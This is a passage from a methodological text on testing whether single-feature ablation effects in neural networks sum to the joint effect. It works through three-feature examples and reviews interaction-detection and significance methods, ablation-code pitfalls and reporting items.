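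2. Run the complete input, each single ablation and the joint ablation of all features.
3. Subtract the sum of the single-feature effects from the joint effect. The difference is the gap.
4. Ablate pairs of features to find out where the gap comes from.
5. Repeat the test from the all-baseline input, restoring one feature at a time, and then repeat everything with a second baseline.

The first step matters because each choice can create or remove a gap. Merging two interacting features into one hides their interaction, and switching from log-odds to probabilities can create an interaction that wasn't there. Trying several versions and reporting the one with the smallest gap will make the network look more additive than it is. Researchers should also decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable, for example 5% of the joint effect.

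If the network is deterministic, the gap for one input is exact apart from rounding error. A study of many inputs should report the average absolute gap, because positive and negative gaps would otherwise cancel.

### A three-feature example

Take f = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.5·x3, the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zero for every feature.

| Features at baseline | Output | Effect | Sum of single effects |
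|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | | |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first five runs give a gap of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so the effects don't sum. The pair ablations show that the whole gap comes from the interaction between features 1 and 2, which has a residual of 1, while the other two pairs have residuals of zero. If the pair residuals had not added up to the gap, the rest would have come from the interaction of all three features.

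Restoring one feature at a time from the all-baseline input gives effects of 1, 1 and 0.5 for features 1, 2 and 3. Feature 3 has the same effect when it is removed from the original input, but removing feature 1 or 2 alone has no effect. With three features, this check needs no new runs, because restoring one feature produces the same input as removing the other two.

When the baseline is 0.5 for every feature, the single effects are 0, 0 and 0.25, and the joint effect is 0.25. The gap is now zero because x1 + x2 never falls below 1. The study should report both results: the effects sum with a baseline of 0.5 but not with a baseline of zero. The choice of constant is a less likely explanation for an interaction when two baselines agree. In GPT-2 small, for example, two baselines agreed on the signs of the MLP residuals that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured.

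### Interactions that cancel in the total

Suppose the second term of the example is a ReLU that needs both feature 1 and feature 3:

f = min(1, x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 + x3 − 1).

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 2. Replacing the features with zero one at a time gives effects of 1, 0 and 1, which sum to 2. Replacing all three together also gives an effect of 2, so the gap is zero and the effects pass the first check.

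| Pair | Joint effect | Sum of single effects | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Features 1 and 2 can substitute for each other, while features 1 and 3 only work together, and the two residuals cancel in the total. Removing features 1, 2 and 3 one at a time gives effects of 1, 0 and 1, while restoring them one at a time gives 1, 1 and 0. The difference reveals a problem with features 2 and 3, but not with feature 1, even though it interacts with both of the others.

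A feature's restore-one effect minus its remove-one effect equals the sum of all the residuals that include that feature. Comparing the two effects can therefore detect interactions that cancel across the whole input, but not ones that cancel within a single feature's sum. A study that claims no two features interact has to test pairs of features.

### How many runs each check takes

| Check | Runs for d features | d = 16 | d = 100 |
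|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablations and the joint one | d + 2 | 18 | 102 |
| The same, plus restoring each feature | 2d + 2 | 34 | 202 |
| Single ablations, the joint one and all pairs | d(d + 1)/2 + 2 | 138 | 5,052 |
| Every combination | 2^d | 65,536 | about 10^30 |

When d is large, testing all pairs takes about d²/2 runs for each input and baseline, so testing all pairs of 100 features on 1,000 inputs with one baseline would take about five million runs. Testing only pairs of features whose remove-one and restore-one effects differ takes fewer runs. This would find the interacting pair in the first example, but in the second it would test only features 2 and 3, the one pair without an interaction.

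### Sampling random subsets

When there are too many combinations to run, a researcher can ablate random sets of features, fit an additive model to some of these runs and test its predictions on the rest. A second model adds a term for each pair of features. If the pair terms clearly improve the held-out predictions, the features interact. If neither model predicts well, the interactions may involve larger sets, or there may be too few runs to estimate the pair terms.

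In the first example, if each feature is on or off with equal probability, the output has a variance of 1/4 and the best additive model has a mean squared error of 1/16. The additive model therefore explains 75% of the variance, and adding the pair terms raises this to 100%. The additive model gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5, although the single-feature effects are 0, 0 and 0.5. A study should report the fitted coefficients separately from the single-feature effects because they measure different things.

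The held-out test is essential because a model with many coefficients can fit its training data well by chance, and with 100 features the pairwise model has 5,051 coefficients. The sampled sets should also resemble the ones the study's claims cover. If a claim is about removing up to five sentences from a prompt, each sampled set should contain up to five sentences, not half of the prompt.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies subset sampling to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences. A 24-sentence prompt has almost 17 million possible subsets. The method samples some of them, gives more weight to those close to the original prompt, and fits a sparse linear model, using cross-validation to decide how strongly to shrink the coefficients. Cross-validation helps to find a good additive model, but a study can only tell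 whether an additive model is good enough by comparing it with one that allows interactions.

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) turns that comparison into a stopping rule for studies of internal components. The researcher first tests the simplest model on held-out interventions of the intended size. Pair terms are worth adding only if the error stays above the noise level and the larger model reproducibly reduces it.

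The rule gave different results in two language models. In GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, an interaction term was needed. Erramilli tested three pairings of head groups, and the most useful for prediction paired the heads that copy the correct name with those that push against it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an additive model of how interventions change the model's refusals had a held-out R² of 0.983, and adding pair terms did not detectably improve it.

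Erramilli calibrated the additive model for Qwen by adjusting it to fit measured responses. In another of his experiments, multiplying the effects estimated from gradients by one fitted number raised the held-out R² from 0.818 to 0.960. Scaling can correct these estimates because gradients describe tiny changes, but it can't repair single-feature effects that don't sum. In the three-feature example, multiplying the single effects by 3 would match the joint effect of 1.5, but it would also predict an effect of 1.5 for feature 3 alone, three times its actual effect.

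### Analysis of variance on a grid

An ablation compares only two values of each feature, but *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses analysis of variance to look for interactions over a feature's whole range. It divides each feature's values into a few bins, runs the network on the rows of a dataset, and fits one table of effects for each feature and one for each pair. It then shifts the numbers in each pair's table so that every row and column sums to zero, which leaves only the part that separate effects can't explain. The root mean square of the shifted table measures the strength of the interaction.

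With two equally common values per feature, this is the classical factorial experiment, in which a researcher tests every combination of high and low settings. For features 1 and 2 in the three-feature example, every entry in the centred table is +¼ or −¼, so the strength is ¼. In this two-value case, the strength is always a quarter of the size of the interaction residual.

Kim and colleagues tested ORACLE on small networks for three tabular regression tasks with five to eight features. It ranked the strongest interactions more accurately than five methods based on Shapley values. Some advantage was to be expected, because accuracy was measured against an analysis-of-variance decomposition of the network, which ORACLE estimates and the Shapley methods don't. ORACLE's accuracy also depended on the number of bins. On data about aircraft wing noise, its ranking score (maximum 1) was 0.98 with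 five bins but 0.85 with nine, because many cells then contained too little data.

ORACLE measures interactions only between pairs of features, and its theory in effect requires independent features, because the proof that the effects don't overlap uses a step that can fail when features are correlated. In the earlier example, f(x1, x2) = x1 and the two inputs are always equal. Under the paper's definition, each input gets a main effect of x1 − ½, and the pair gets an interaction of ½ − x1 to correct for the double counting. The interaction is never zero, even though the network is additive.

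### Looking for interactions in local effects

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) starts by dividing one feature's range into small intervals and measuring how much the output changes across an interval for each row of data, keeping the other features at their actual values. Without interactions, this change is the same for every row. In the three-feature example, moving x1 from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the output by 0.1 if x2 is 0.2 but doesn't change it if x2 is 0.8. The value of x3 makes no difference, so x1 interacts with x2 but not with x3.

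SAILS fits an additive model to these changes in each interval, with the other features as inputs, and tests whether each feature's curve is flat. The p-values are only a rule of thumb, as Heiß and colleagues acknowledge, because the usual test assumes random errors and a network's outputs have none. The p-values also don't measure how large an interaction is. Applied to electricity use in the Moroccan city of Tetouan, SAILS flagged all six other features as interacting with solar radiation, each with a p-value below one in a billion.

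In simulations with nine features, SAILS reliably found the five that interacted with the first one and rarely flagged the three that didn't. This remained true when some features were strongly correlated. SAILS made slightly more errors when three or more features interacted jointly, because it assumes features interact only in pairs.

For example, if a network computes x1x2x3, the change caused by x1 is proportional to x2x3. If x2 and x3 are independent and average zero, the best additive model of x2x3 is zero everywhere, so SAILS could miss both features. Heiß and colleagues recommend checking how well the additive models fit, which would reveal this problem. So far, SAILS is designed only for regression.

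ORACLE and SAILS can help identify which pairs of features to ablate, but they can't replace the ablations. This is because they describe the network on or near the data, and a baseline such as a grey square may move the input far from the data.

### Testing whether a feature matters

In *AICO*, Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026) test whether a feature improves a model's predictions. For each row of test data, they replace the feature with a reference value, usually its mean, and record how much the prediction error increases. Then they count the rows with an increase. If the feature doesn't help, an increase should be no more likely than heads in a fair coin toss. With 100 rows and a 5% significance level, the feature is always called significant if the error increases in at least 59 rows. If it increases in exactly 58, the feature is called significant at random about a quarter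 of the time, which makes the false-positive rate exactly 5%.

AICO needs no retraining, but it needs the correct answers for the test data. It also assumes the changes in error are independent across rows and have a continuous distribution with a single median. In a simulation with 12 relevant and 7 irrelevant features, AICO selected every relevant feature and no irrelevant ones in all ten repetitions.

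A version that starts with every feature at its reference value and restores one was less likely than the usual version to detect features that act mainly through interactions. For example, one term in the simulation was 2x4x5, where both features average zero. With x5 set to its mean, the term stays at zero when x4 is restored. The usual version can miss two features when either one alone is enough to produce the effect.

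AICO can also test groups of features, but comparing a group's result with its members' results doesn't test additivity, because errors may not add up even when the effects on the output do. Suppose a network computes x1 + x2, the input is (1, 1) and the correct answer is 2. Replacing either input with zero lowers the output by 1 and replacing both lowers it by 2, but the squared error rises from 0 to 1 in the first case and from 0 to 4 in the second. A study could instead apply the same coin-toss test to the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects, by counting the inputs for which the joint effect is larger. With enough inputs, even a tiny gap becomes statistically significant, so the study should also report the gap's size.

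### Implementation errors, floors and matched controls

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code for ablating attention heads and found that it removed part of every head's contribution instead of one whole head. In GPT-2, each attention layer computes the heads' outputs separately and then mixes them, and the code set a slice of numbers to zero after the mixing. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects from this code had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and no head was among the five most important in both sets of results.

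Similar mistakes are possible with inputs. Image software often rescales pixels so that zero means an average colour, and setting pixels to zero after that step gives them that colour instead of black. Huang's corrected code automatically tests that the ablation changes only the intended numbers and that undoing it restores the original output. For an additivity study, it is also useful to test the code on a small function with known answers, such as the three-feature example.

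The audit also shows why accuracy is a poor output measure. GPT-2 small scored 0% on an arithmetic task and 99.5% on a task of copying a word sequence. At 0%, no ablation can lower accuracy further. If all single and joint effects are zero for this reason, they sum perfectly, but we learn nothing about how the network combines its inputs. Near 100%, two ablations might each reduce the model's confidence without changing its answer, but change the answer when combined. The ablated features would then look redundant even if their effects on the log-odds add up. Huang used the log-probability of the correct answer, which still varied in both tasks, though log-odds are safer for testing sums.

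Huang then chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. Their average effect was 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random groups of five heads and 0.051 for random groups from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random groups of either kind had as large an effect. But there was little evidence that the chosen heads mattered specifically for copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by a larger margin than in most random groups (p = 0.078), but this result was weaker in a larger repetition (p = 0.274). All of these ablations used zeros, so some of the effects may be the network's reactions to unusual values.

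An additivity study can use the same design. If it searches thousands of pairs for the largest residual, it should choose the pair using one set of inputs and measure its residual on another, because the largest of many measurements tends to overstate the true value. It should also compare the gap for an interesting group of features with the gaps for random groups of the same size.

Huang's random groups needed no extra runs because he averaged single-head effects he had already measured. Testing additivity takes one more run per group and input, to measure the joint effect. Gong and colleagues compared their 11 name-copying heads with a random group of the same size in this way. Matching the groups by the size of their single effects would be better still, since features that hardly affect the output will usually have a small gap as well.

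### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items, R1 to R10, for studies that divide a prediction among input features. It is a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and it doesn't cover internal components. Most of the items apply directly to an additivity test:

| Item | What an additivity study should state |
|---|---|
| R1 | The network, the inputs, and the output with its scale |
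| R2 | What counts as one feature, and how features were grouped |
| R3 | The baseline for each feature |
| R4 | That a constant replaces each feature, as opposed to deletion or averaging |
| R5, R7 | Which sets were ablated or how they were sampled, with the number of runs, random seeds and uncertainty |
| R9 | How well the single effects predict the effects of larger sets |
| R10 | Known problems, such as features that already equal their baseline |

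R9 calls for a measure of how faithful the scores are to the network. One suggested measure, infidelity, is the mean squared error between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. If the study changes the input by setting random groups of features to baseline, infidelity is the average squared gap.

R6 covers which mathematical properties the method guarantees. This matters for Shapley values because they always sum to the joint effect, so their sum isn't evidence of additivity. R8 covers whether the scores change when the network's weights are randomised. It is less important here because ablation effects come directly from the network's outputs.

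No item explicitly requires the joint effect, so a study should add it, along with any pair residuals it measured. For the three-feature example, the study would report that a baseline of zero gives single effects of 0, 0 and 0.5, a joint effect of 1.5, and only one non-zero pair residual, +1 for features 1 and 2. It would also report that a baseline of 0.5 gives single effects of 0, 0 and 0.25, which sum to the joint effect.
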